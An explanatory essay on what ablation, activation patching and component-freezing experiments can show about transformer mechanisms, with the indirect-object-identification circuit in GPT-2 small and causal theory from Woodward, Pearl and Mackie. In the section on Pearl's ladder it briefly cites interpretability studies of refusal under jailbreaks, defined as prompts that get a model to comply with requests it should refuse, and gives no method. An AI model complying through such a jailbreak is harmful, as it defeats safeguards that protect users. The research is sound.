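# What component-freezing experiments can and cannot establish about neural network mechanisms

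## What is a component-freezing experiment?

A component-freezing experiment tests how a neural network works by holding one part of it fixed while the rest runs or trains as usual. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and measures how well the network performs it. The researcher then fixes one part at some value and measures again. If performance changes, researchers usually conclude that the part is involved in the behaviour.

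Component-freezing experiments are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The survey separates methods that only observe a network, such as plotting its weights, from methods that alter it, such as freezing. In this field, a component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can record and overwrite. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour.

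### A transformer as a graph of components

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position carries a running vector through the network, called the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer uses the stream to compute an update and adds it back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

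Attention heads do part of the writing. A head moves information from one token position to another. At the current position it computes a query, at each earlier position a key, and the match between query and key sets how much attention the head pays to that position. The head then copies a transformed version of what it finds there. The heads of one layer work in parallel and add their results separately, so a researcher can overwrite one of them and leave its neighbours in the same layer untouched. The MLP layers do the rest of the writing. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of neurons that works on one position at a time. If $x$ is the stream entering a layer, $h_j$ the heads and $m$ the MLP, the layer computes

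$$x' = x + \sum_j h_j(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + m(x').$$

Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so each component can affect the output and every component in the layers above it. The components and their possible influences on each other form the nodes and edges of a graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its graph contains 144 heads plus the MLPs.

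Normalisation complicates this sum. Before each component reads the stream, and once more before the output, the network subtracts the vector's mean and divides by a measure of its spread. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so removing one component's contribution changes the divisor and rescales all the others. Elhage and colleagues left out normalisation to simplify their mathematics, but someone running a freezing experiment on a real model has to decide how to handle it.

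At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next word. Take the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The logit difference is the score for the right answer, Mary, minus the score for the competing answer, John. Write $o_c$ for what component $c$ added to the stream at the last position, $u_t$ for the fixed vector that scores token $t$, and $s$ for the final divisor. Then, up to constants,

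$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c o_c \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}).$$

Much of the logit difference's appeal is that each component has its own term in the sum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to the alternatives. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, but raises the logit difference by 2 in either case. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. However, it can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. If a network is confidently wrong, almost any damage that makes it less confident will improve the logit difference, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

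### Indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-studied example in the field, a task called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it to try to explain one natural behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output. Each sentence introduces two people, then repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the model has to name the other. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the mean logit difference between the indirect object and the subject was 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

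Their proposed circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads, get the same information by another route. At the last word of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then read from the second "John" and write into the queries of the name-mover heads, which makes those heads attend less to John. The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. Two negative name movers lower the output score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that these make the model less confident, so that it avoids a heavy penalty when it is wrong.

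Freezing identified the heads but did not show what they do. To find out what the name movers do, Wang and colleagues measured where these heads attend (on average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object) and tested whether they copy names in general. The test passed name tokens through each head's copying weights and counted how often the same name was among the top five predictions. The three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

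A series of swaps tested whether the S-inhibition heads transmit which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Inserting outputs from sentences in which only the position information was reversed took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured the wrong name. Reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77. Both signals therefore contribute, but position matters more.

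Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they removed all three at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a larger direct effect on the output than before. Wang and colleagues took the eight with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class and called them "backup name movers", attributing to them the job of taking over when the regular ones fail. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers in behaviour. The word "backup" is also disputed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) find that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit already push against the name movers' signal in the intact model, which suggests that removal releases an existing opposition rather than switching on a backup.

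GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the example because people worked it out by hand, including what happens when whole groups of heads are removed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) includes experiments on the same task in larger models: LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

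### Three families of freezing

In a component-freezing experiment, researchers hold a component's output or weights at a chosen value while the rest of the network runs or trains. What they hold, and at what value, determines which question they can answer.

| What the researcher holds fixed | At what value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A component's output during a run | Zero | Does the behaviour need this component to write anything at all? |
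| | Its average over many inputs | Does it need the part of the output that varies between inputs? |
| | Its value on some other input | Does it need an output that fits this input? |
| | Its value on a matched input | Does it need the particular fact on which the two inputs differ? |
| A component's output while something else changes | Its value in the unaltered run | How much of the other change passes through this component? |
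| A component's weights during training | Their untrained starting values | Can the network learn the behaviour without adjusting this component? |

Suppose a researcher overwrites the output of name mover 9.9 at the last word of the Mary-and-John sentence. With zero ablation, the head adds nothing to the stream. With mean ablation, it adds its average output, which still indicates that a name should come next but favours no particular name. With resample ablation, it adds its output from another sentence, such as one about Alice. All three are ablations because they are meant to remove the head's contribution.

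Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation first and got noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a constant. They switched to mean values computed over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice. They also averaged within each template separately to preserve the sentence's grammar.

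Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another, usually similar, input. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over plain ablation in most situations because it lets the researcher choose which information to change. In their example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same phrase in Italian finds the components that track the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that track the landmark. Neither patch will find a component whose output is the same for both prompts, however much the behaviour depends on it.

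**Holding a component at its clean value.** When a researcher alters one head, every later component that reads from the stream recomputes, and some of the change in the output arrives by way of those components. The whole change is the total effect. To find the direct effect, the researcher holds specified later components at the values they had in the unaltered run, so that they cannot pass the change on. Wang and colleagues use the word "freezing" for this case alone, and built their main technique, path patching, on it. To measure how a head $h$ directly affects the output, they

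1. run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and save all the activations;
2. run the original sentence again with $h$ at its value from the three-name sentence and every other head at its original value;
3. read off the logit difference.

*Interpretability in the Wild* identified the name mover heads in GPT-2 small by patching attention heads one at a time and measuring each head's direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in logit difference. The experiment froze the other attention heads but let the MLPs and normalisation recompute, so "direct" here means "through no other attention head". An experiment that also froze the MLPs would measure a narrower effect under the same name.

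Freezing can also test whether a network's response to damage runs through a particular component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, which lowered the logit difference on their prompts from 2.57 to 2.29. They then froze the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference dropped by a further 0.57. In another run, they froze the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model so that an ablation could not rescale everything downstream.

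Some component-freezing experiments leave part of a network untrained. The intervention lasts for the whole of training, so these experiments compare two networks with different training histories. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which some weights stayed at their random starting values. Their Frozen-QK variant never updates the weights that compute queries and keys, and their Frozen-MLP variant never updates the MLPs.

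A component with frozen weights can still produce different outputs. In Frozen-QK, the attention pattern varies with the input, and it can also change over training because the layers that feed the frozen weights keep learning. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues built a third variant, MixiT, which replaces the attention pattern with a random one that is the same for every input. Researchers can also freeze weights partway through training. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) copied a one-layer model every 50 training steps, froze the copy's attention weights, and trained only its MLP.

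### Two directions of patching

Activation patching requires a clean run, on an input that produces the behaviour, and a corrupted run, on a matched input that does not. Researchers can copy activations from either run into the other.

In noising, the researcher runs the clean input and inserts one component's output from the corrupted run. For head 9.9 that means running the Mary-and-John sentence with the head's output taken from a sentence about, say, Alice, Bob and Charlie, and recording how far the logit difference falls. Denoising goes the other way. The researcher runs the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, inserts the output that 9.9 produced on the Mary-and-John sentence, and records how far the preference for Mary over John recovers. With $Y$ for the logit difference and $M$ for the patched component, the two measured effects are

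$$\text{noising: } Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean},\, M \leftarrow \text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{denoising: } Y(\text{corrupted},\, M \leftarrow \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}).$$

The noising and denoising effects of a component would be equal if the effects of components added up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Head 9.9 had a noising effect of 0.294 and a denoising effect of 2.575, ranking twelfth in the model by noising and first by denoising. They call the gap between the two effects an interaction because it measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the other components.

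The size of the gap depends partly on the corrupted input. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51. However, a swapped sentence still repeats a name in the same place, so the heads that detect repetition respond almost identically to the original and swapped sentences. Noising with swapped names would put all four induction heads outside the top 26, while with three unrelated names, one of them ranks second.

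### From a changed output to a part of the mechanism

Researchers usually run these experiments to get from "the output changed when we froze X" to "X is part of how the network does this", and the field's vocabulary encourages that inference. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, lists noising as a measure of "necessity" and denoising as a measure of "sufficiency". Heimersheim and Nanda, who otherwise give many warnings, write in their summary that a successful noising result "implies the components are part of the circuit".

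That inference starts from the observation that, on certain inputs, replacing X's output with a particular value changed a particular score, and it takes two steps. The first concludes that X's ordinary output was supporting the behaviour. This ignores the replacement value, which might have caused the change by itself. The second concludes that X is part of how the network produces the behaviour, but a component can support a behaviour without belonging to the mechanism in any interesting sense.

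In early checks on GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well at naming the indirect object when they knocked out any single MLP except the first. The drop in score from knocking out the first MLP doesn't show whether it helps identify the indirect object or prepares every token for every task the model performs. When they knocked out all the later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task, even though it had done well without any one of them. A component may therefore be part of the mechanism even if freezing it alone changes nothing.

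## Does freezing a component count as a causal intervention?

Overwriting the output of one attention head and measuring the drop in score resembles an ordinary experiment, in which a researcher changes one thing, leaves the rest alone and sees what happens. Whether the result supports a causal claim depends on what "cause" means. Interpretability researchers often use the interventionist theory that the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y under stated background conditions.

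X and Y are variables, meaning quantities that can take more than one value. X might be the vector that head 9.9 adds to the stream at the last word of the Mary-and-John sentence, and Y the logit difference. The background is whatever else affects Y: the prompt, the weights, and the outputs of components that do not depend on X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry that Woodward wrote, defines the size of an effect relative to this background, because other causes of Y can alter how much X matters. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(X=x)$ means that something outside the system sets X to $x$, as opposed to someone observing that X equals $x$. The effect of changing X from $x'$ to $x$ in background $B$ is then

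$$Y_{do(X=x),\,B} - Y_{do(X=x'),\,B}.$$

The noising and denoising results for head 9.9 are very different, but they do not conflict. Noising measures this kind of effect against the background of the clean prompt, and denoising measures it against the corrupted one. Neither result is the head's effect in general.

The word "some" makes the theory permissive. Writing a large enough vector into almost any component will change the logits, so by this standard almost every component causes almost every output. A useful claim has to specify which change in X makes which difference to Y. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, point out that Woodward treats all causal claims as contrastive, meaning that they explain why an outcome occurred instead of some alternative.

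### What makes a manipulation an intervention

Not every way of changing X is a good test of what X causes. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms. If an experimenter sets the needle by hand to match the air pressure, storms will still follow low readings, even though the needle has no influence on the weather. A drug trial can have a different problem. Patients who receive a useless drug may recover because they expect to, so giving the drug changes their health through their expectations rather than through its chemistry.

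Woodward rules out such cases with four conditions. An intervention on X with respect to Y

1. sets the value of X;
2. overrides X's other causes, so that X depends on nothing else while the intervention lasts;
3. reaches Y, if at all, only through X;
4. is independent of Y's other causes, except those on the route through X.

The conditions are stated in causal terms, which looks circular. Woodward accepts that they cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but argues that they are still informative. Checking whether a manipulation of X qualifies requires knowing about other causal relations, such as whether the manipulation affects Y other than through X, but it doesn't require already knowing whether X causes Y. For a neural network, most of those other relations are specified in the code.

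### Overwriting an activation

A line of code can set X and cut it off from its usual causes by discarding the head's computed output and passing on a replacement. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network, calls this a hard intervention, in which a constant replaces the function that used to compute X. Researchers also often steer a model by adding a vector to an activation. This is a soft intervention, because the activation still depends on the prompt as well as on the edit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which people receive random amounts of extra income on top of what they earn. Soft interventions can reveal causes too, but they cannot show what happens when X stops varying with the prompt.

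The edit also affects the output only through X, provided that X is the whole vector the head writes. Later components and the normalisation divisors change too, but they do so because the edit altered the residual stream. The rescaling makes direct effects harder to measure, but the edit still counts as an intervention.

The condition can fail if the researcher describes X more narrowly, for example as the name that head 9.9 copies. Setting the head's output to zero removes the name, but it also removes the constant part of the output, which later components may rely on. The edit can then affect the model's output other than through X, as the useless drug did. Wang and colleagues' switch to mean ablation avoids this problem.

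In medicine, it is hard to make an intervention independent of Y's other causes, so researchers randomise trials. In a network, the prompt influences the head and nearly everything else. A replacement taken from the same sentence with the names swapped depends on the prompt, much as the experimenter's needle setting depended on the air pressure. However, the researcher compares two runs on the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain a difference between them. Neither can earlier layers or neighbouring heads, because the same weights and input give them the same activations in both runs. The replacement's dependence on the prompt is a problem only if the researcher compares frozen runs on one set of prompts with intact runs on another.

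Freezing an activation is about as clean an intervention as any science has. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure and manipulate with perfect precision.

A freezing experiment that satisfies Woodward's four conditions may still be uninformative. The conditions restrict how X gets its value, but they don't require that X would ever take that value by itself. Zero ablation may satisfy all four and still put the network in an off-distribution state. It then measures the effect of setting X to zero, which may have little to do with what X contributes on ordinary prompts.

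### Total and direct effects

The effect of even a clean intervention can depend on what else the researcher holds fixed. Suppose a network has two components, A and B. On some prompt, A outputs 2. B receives A's output and outputs $0.5 - 0.75A = -1$. The network's output is $Y = A + B = 1$.

Now set A to 0. If B recomputes, it writes 0.5 and the output is 0.5, a loss of 0.5. If the researcher holds B at its clean value of −1, the output is −1, a loss of 2. In do-notation,

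$$\text{total effect} = Y_{do(A=2)} - Y_{do(A=0)} = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

$$\text{controlled direct effect} = Y_{do(A=2,\,B=-1)} - Y_{do(A=0,\,B=-1)} = 1 - (-1) = 2.$$

The two figures differ by 1.5 because B rose by that amount when A was deleted, a toy version of the self-repair that researchers find in real models. Neither figure is more correct. The first measures how deleting A changes the output, and the second measures how much A contributes directly.

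If B wrote $0.5 - A$, the output would be 0.5 whatever A did, so A would not be a cause by the definition at the start of this section. The encyclopedia entry discusses a similar structure, in which two routes from X to Y cancel, and concludes that "cause" has two senses. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y. It is a direct cause if some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold all the other variables fixed. In the cancelling version, A is a direct cause of the output but not a total cause.

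"All the other variables" means all those in a chosen set. Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* quotes the definition from *Making Things Happen*, which makes direct causation relative to a set V. A's direct effect is 2 if V contains A, B and the output, but the "direct" effect is 0.5 if the researcher leaves B out of V, because nothing then holds B fixed. For example, path patching on GPT-2 small left the MLPs out of its set, so nothing held them fixed.

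The measured effect can also depend on the value at which the researcher holds B. It doesn't in this example, because the output is the sum of A and B, but the later layers of a transformer do more than add. Path patching holds each later head at its clean value, which varies from prompt to prompt. Pearl calls the average of such effects a natural direct effect and uses "controlled direct effect" only for experiments that hold B at one value throughout. On a single prompt, with B at its clean value, the natural and controlled direct effects are equal.

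### Modularity and invariance

The A and B example assumes that changing A's output leaves B's mechanism intact. When A drops to 0, B's output changes from −1 to 0.5, but B still computes $0.5 - 0.75A$. Pearl's models are systems of equations in which each equation stands for a separate mechanism, and he assumes that one can disrupt any mechanism without disrupting the others, a property called modularity. Brains may not have this property, since tissue can reorganise after an injury, but a trained network has it by construction because overwriting one activation leaves every weight unchanged.

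Modularity makes the causal structure more than a convenient way of writing down the data. Substituting B's equation into the output equation gives $Y = 0.5 + 0.25A$, which omits B but fits every ordinary run as well as the original pair does. The original pair implies that freezing B at a new value will change the output, while a model in which A alone determines the output implies that it will not. Only an experiment on B can show which is right, however many activations a researcher records by passive observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same argument with a pair of regression models.

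In *Position*, a paper about causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) seem to doubt that networks are modular in this sense. They write that patching and steering also change how the rest of the network processes a variable, so an observed effect may reflect the editing procedure. Taken literally, the claim about processing is wrong for patching, since the rest of the network applies the same functions as before. But those functions are nonlinear, so an unusual input can fall in a range where they behave differently.

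Woodward's notion of invariance helps to state the worry precisely. As White and d'Avila Garcez explain it, a generalisation relating X to Y is invariant if it holds under at least one testing intervention, meaning one that changes X and thereby changes Y. The generalisation may still be true only within a certain domain. The network's own functions hold for any replacement value, because they are the program. But researchers usually explain a network with summaries, such as "this head copies names" or a straight line fitted to some runs. Such a summary is invariant only over the prompts and replacement values for which it holds, and researchers can find that range only by testing it.

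### When the variable is a concept

Many causal claims in interpretability are about concepts. A researcher finds a direction in activation space that makes the model more polite, or more likely to refuse, and concludes that the model represents politeness or has a variable for refusal. The edit to the activations is as clean as before, but it is much less clear that the edit intervenes on the concept.

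Nobody can change a model's honesty without changing its activations, so intervening on a concept would be impossible if the activations had to stay the same. Woodward argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) that they don't have to, because an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes the lower-level state that realises it, and this state is not a rival cause that the experimenter must control for. Interventions on a mechanism and its parts raise a related difficulty.

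A more serious problem is that freezing a component can change concepts other than the one being studied. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe how networks spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. Suppose two neurons have activations $n_1 = 3$ and $n_2 = 1$, that honesty is $h = n_1 + n_2 = 4$, and that politeness is $p = n_1 - n_2 = 2$. Setting the first neuron to 0 changes honesty to 1 and politeness to −1, so a change in the output could be due to either concept.

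A better edit sets $h$ to 0 and keeps $p$ at 2, which requires $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = -1$. These values depend on what $p$ was beforehand, so the edit cannot be made by fixing the neurons at constants. Because hard interventions on neurons cannot isolate quantities that overlap in the same neurons, Geiger and colleagues define a more general operation that turns old mechanisms into new ones. Under certain conditions, this operation amounts to a hard intervention on translated variables, here $h$ and $p$ in place of $n_1$ and $n_2$.

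Changing variables works for two concepts and two neurons, but not if we add a third concept, confidence, with $q = n_1$. Then $h = 2q - p$, so no edit can change honesty while holding both politeness and confidence fixed. The edit that kept politeness fixed changed confidence from 3 to 1. Researchers call representing more concepts than dimensions superposition, and they think it is common in language models.

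Baumgartner shows that Woodward has given two answers about the claim that honesty causes some output when it is impossible to intervene on honesty while holding the other variables fixed. In the 2003 book, the claim is false, because X is a direct cause of Y only if such an intervention on X is possible. By 2008, Woodward treated that possibility as a precondition for the claim to make sense, so the claim is ill-defined. The later answer seems to fit the network better, because it would be odd to conclude that honesty, politeness and confidence all have no causal effect when changing them together changes the output.

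A claim about the effect of changing X may also be ill-defined because different ways of changing X have different results. Epidemiologists have raised this problem about obesity, since people can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, and the consequences for their health differ. Two directions that both raise a model's honesty score may likewise differ in their other effects.

Millière and Buckner describe a more selective edit, iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues developed to remove a property such as grammatical number from a model's representations. The method trains a linear classifier to detect whether a word is singular or plural, deletes the direction the classifier uses, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. If the model's performance then suffers, it was probably using grammatical number. Millière and Buckner liken this to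 an intervention that breaks one link and leaves the other mechanisms intact. The comparison holds only if no other property that matters to the task shares the deleted directions. In the example with two neurons, deleting the honesty direction preserved politeness but altered confidence.

Joshi and colleagues sensibly distinguish between showing that a steering vector can change a model's behaviour and showing that it corresponds to a variable the model computes with. For the second claim, they ask for evidence that the vector transfers to other kinds of prompt, that it is specific to the concept, and that interventions on it combine properly with the model's other computations. They also note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, methods that learn concepts from examples will not recover them separately.

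### Pearl's ladder and the single prompt

Joshi and colleagues organise these cautions with Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. Association concerns which things occur together. Intervention concerns what happens when something changes X. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular past case had X been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues' main example is refusal, including what happens after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

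| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
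| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, would a given change have caused refusal? | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming a higher rung than the evidence reached. The count depends on how one ranks verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, which many researchers who use the word would dispute. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology and do not infer that the findings are unreliable.

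Their most disputable claim concerns necessity. Suppose a researcher patches a set of components S over many prompts and the average output shifts. Joshi and colleagues say this places the evidence on the second rung. The claim that S was necessary belongs on the third, because it means that on a specific input $x_0$, ablating S would have changed the output:

$$Y_{S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq Y(x_0).$$

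They conclude that interventional evidence cannot establish it, and elsewhere describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

This would be right in medicine, where a patient who took a drug and recovered cannot go back and not take it, and a trial on other patients gives only averages. Pearl's method for answering counterfactuals must first infer the patient's hidden circumstances from what happened, then change the treatment and recompute the outcome. With a network there is nothing hidden to infer, because the researcher has the prompt and the weights. The researcher can run $x_0$ again with S at zero and read off the left-hand side of the inequality. Geiger and colleagues' formal account supports this, because a deterministic model without loops has exactly one solution both before and after a hard intervention.

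Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when activation patching in transformers coincides with a counterfactual. It always does when the edit has a stated replacement value, the input is the same, and any random choices are repeated. Patching can also measure natural direct effects, which require holding a mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment. Doctors have no method they can check for keeping a patient's blood pressure where it would have been without a drug the patient has taken, but a researcher can save B's value from one run of a network and paste it into the next.

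They are right, however, that an average can hide effects on individual prompts. If the logit differences on two prompts are 3 and 1 before an ablation and 1 and 3 after it, the average is 2 both times, although the ablation changed both results. The average can also fall when most prompts are unaffected. To claim that a head was needed on a particular prompt, a researcher has to report the result for that prompt. This requires no extra runs, because the average was calculated from the individual results.

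Researchers must specify a counterfactual before they can answer it by rerunning the network. "Without S" could mean zero, mean or resample ablation, and each gives its own determinate answer. Joshi and colleagues use zero ablation in their formula without defending the choice. They do point out that the researcher must also decide what to hold fixed. In the A and B network, the output without A would have been either 0.5 or −1, depending on whether B is allowed to respond. Someone who asks whether A was necessary could mean either case, and knowing every weight does not settle which.

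Reruns also don't show that S is the only set of components that could have produced the output, or that S matters on untested prompts. Researchers who have the whole network could test any given prompt, but they can run only a sample. For concepts, the difficulty arises before any rerun, because "had the model been less honest" may correspond to many different edits or to none.

Counterfactuals about training need a different experiment. To find out whether GPT-2 small would have learned to name the indirect object if it had never had head 9.9, someone would have to train the model again without that head, on the same data in the same order. Retraining is necessary because the question is about a different network, with different weights.

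## What do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean in these experiments?

Researchers often use the logical terms "necessary" and "sufficient" to report noising and denoising results. X is necessary for Y if Y never occurs without X, and sufficient for Y if Y always occurs when X does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door. If using the key is the only way to open the door without violence, then using the key is necessary for opening it normally. Being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, because knowing that a man is a bachelor is enough to conclude that he is unmarried. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, a 2019 neuroscience paper, gives the strict definition, in which X is logically sufficient for Y if Y cannot fail to hold given X.

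No attention head is necessary or sufficient in this sense. Many language models can complete the Mary-and-John sentence without GPT-2 small's head 9.9, and that head's output would produce no answer without the final step that turns the stream into scores. In Heimersheim and Nanda's more modest terms, noising tests whether an activation is "necessary to maintain" the behaviour, denoising tests whether it is "sufficient to restore" it, and neither result implies the other. The verbs "maintain" and "restore" are useful because they indicate the starting point, which is a run that already shows the behaviour in noising and a run that lacks it in denoising.

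### What the claims are relative to

Even with the verbs added, the phrases leave several things open. Take a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$. Let $Y$ be the metric, $\tau$ the threshold above which the behaviour counts as present, $m(x)$ the output of component $M$ on the clean prompt, and $r$ a replacement value. Let $Z$ describe what happens to the other components: which ones the researcher holds, at what values, and which ones recompute. On this pair of prompts, $M$'s clean output is necessary to maintain the behaviour if

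$$Y(x) > \tau \quad\text{but}\quad Y(x;\, M \leftarrow r,\, Z) \le \tau,$$

and sufficient to restore it if

$$Y(x') \le \tau \quad\text{but}\quad Y(x';\, M \leftarrow m(x),\, Z) > \tau.$$

Changing any of these choices can change whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient. For head 9.9, the result depends on the threshold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the head's noising effect at 0.294. The logit difference on this task is typically about 3.5, so losing 0.294 rarely stops the model from ranking the right name higher. The head is therefore unnecessary on a typical prompt if $\tau$ is zero, but necessary if the researcher counts any drop of more than 0.1 as a failure.

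A claim about many prompts also needs a rule for combining their results. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, scores each example separately. An example passes the necessity test if replacing the chosen components disrupts the original answer, and the sufficiency test if restoring them recovers a correct one. The study then calculates how often examples pass each test and how often they pass both. The joint rate can't be calculated from the other two, because if half the examples pass each test, the components could be both necessary and sufficient on anywhere from none to half of them.

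*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys one method for finding concepts in activations. It also concludes that a component is necessary or sufficient only relative to the interventions and contexts that researchers have tested, because a patch can change the answer by a route the network does not normally use, and the network can use a component but still work without it when other components can do the same job.

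### Two heads and two thresholds

Suppose two networks each have heads A and B. Each head adds 2 to the right answer's score on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one, and nothing else affects that score. A network gives the right answer if that answer scores higher than a rival answer, which always scores 1 in the first network and 3 in the second.

| Head A | Head B | Score | Right answer with threshold 1? | Right answer with threshold 3? |
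|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 4 | yes | yes |
| clean | corrupted | 2 | yes | no |
| corrupted | clean | 2 | yes | no |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | no | no |

With a threshold of 1, patching A's clean output into the corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 2 and restores the right answer. Corrupting A in the clean run lowers the score from 4 to 2, but the answer is still right, so each head is sufficient but not necessary. With a threshold of 3, the same patches produce the same scores, but a score of 2 no longer gives the right answer in either run, so each head is necessary but not sufficient.

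The graded effect of each head is 2 in both networks and in both directions of patching. The heads do not interact, and they do the same thing in each network. The networks differ only in the score the heads must exceed. A researcher who reports only whether the answer changed might conclude that the two networks work in opposite ways. But one can't tell from the figure of 2 alone that one network can lose a head and still answer correctly.

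If the heads contribute unequally, a contributing head can fail both tests. Suppose A adds 3 to the score, B adds 1, and the threshold is 2. A is then both necessary and sufficient, while B is neither, although it supplies a quarter of the score.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe similar cases as logic gates. In an OR gate either input is enough, and in an AND gate both are needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) labels a circuit's connections AND if only noising detects them, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. By this rule, the heads form an OR gate with a threshold of 1 and an AND gate with a threshold of 3. The label depends on the metric as well as the network, because the heads form an ADDER in both networks if the researcher ignores the threshold and looks for any change in the score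 larger than, say, 0.5.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* also describes how an automated search can go wrong on an AND gate. A greedy search makes one change at a time and keeps it if the answer stays the same. With a threshold of 3, it might start from the corrupted run and restore A. The answer doesn't change, so the search labels A irrelevant but leaves it restored. It then restores B, the right answer appears, and the search identifies only B as relevant. If it had started with B, it would have identified only A.

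### INUS conditions and the NESS test

A cause can be neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) gives the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient, because the fire also required inflammable material nearby and the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler. The three conditions were sufficient together, but the other two would not have started the fire without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

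Formally, A is an INUS condition of an outcome if the outcome occurs exactly when

$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } W,$$

where $X$ is whatever else A needs and $W$ covers the other ways of getting the outcome. Neither A nor $X$ may be sufficient alone. The two-head networks are simpler than this. With a threshold of 1 the formula is "A or B", so A needs no partner. With a threshold of 3 it is "A and B", so there is no alternative. Mackie covers both cases by calling A "at least an INUS condition".

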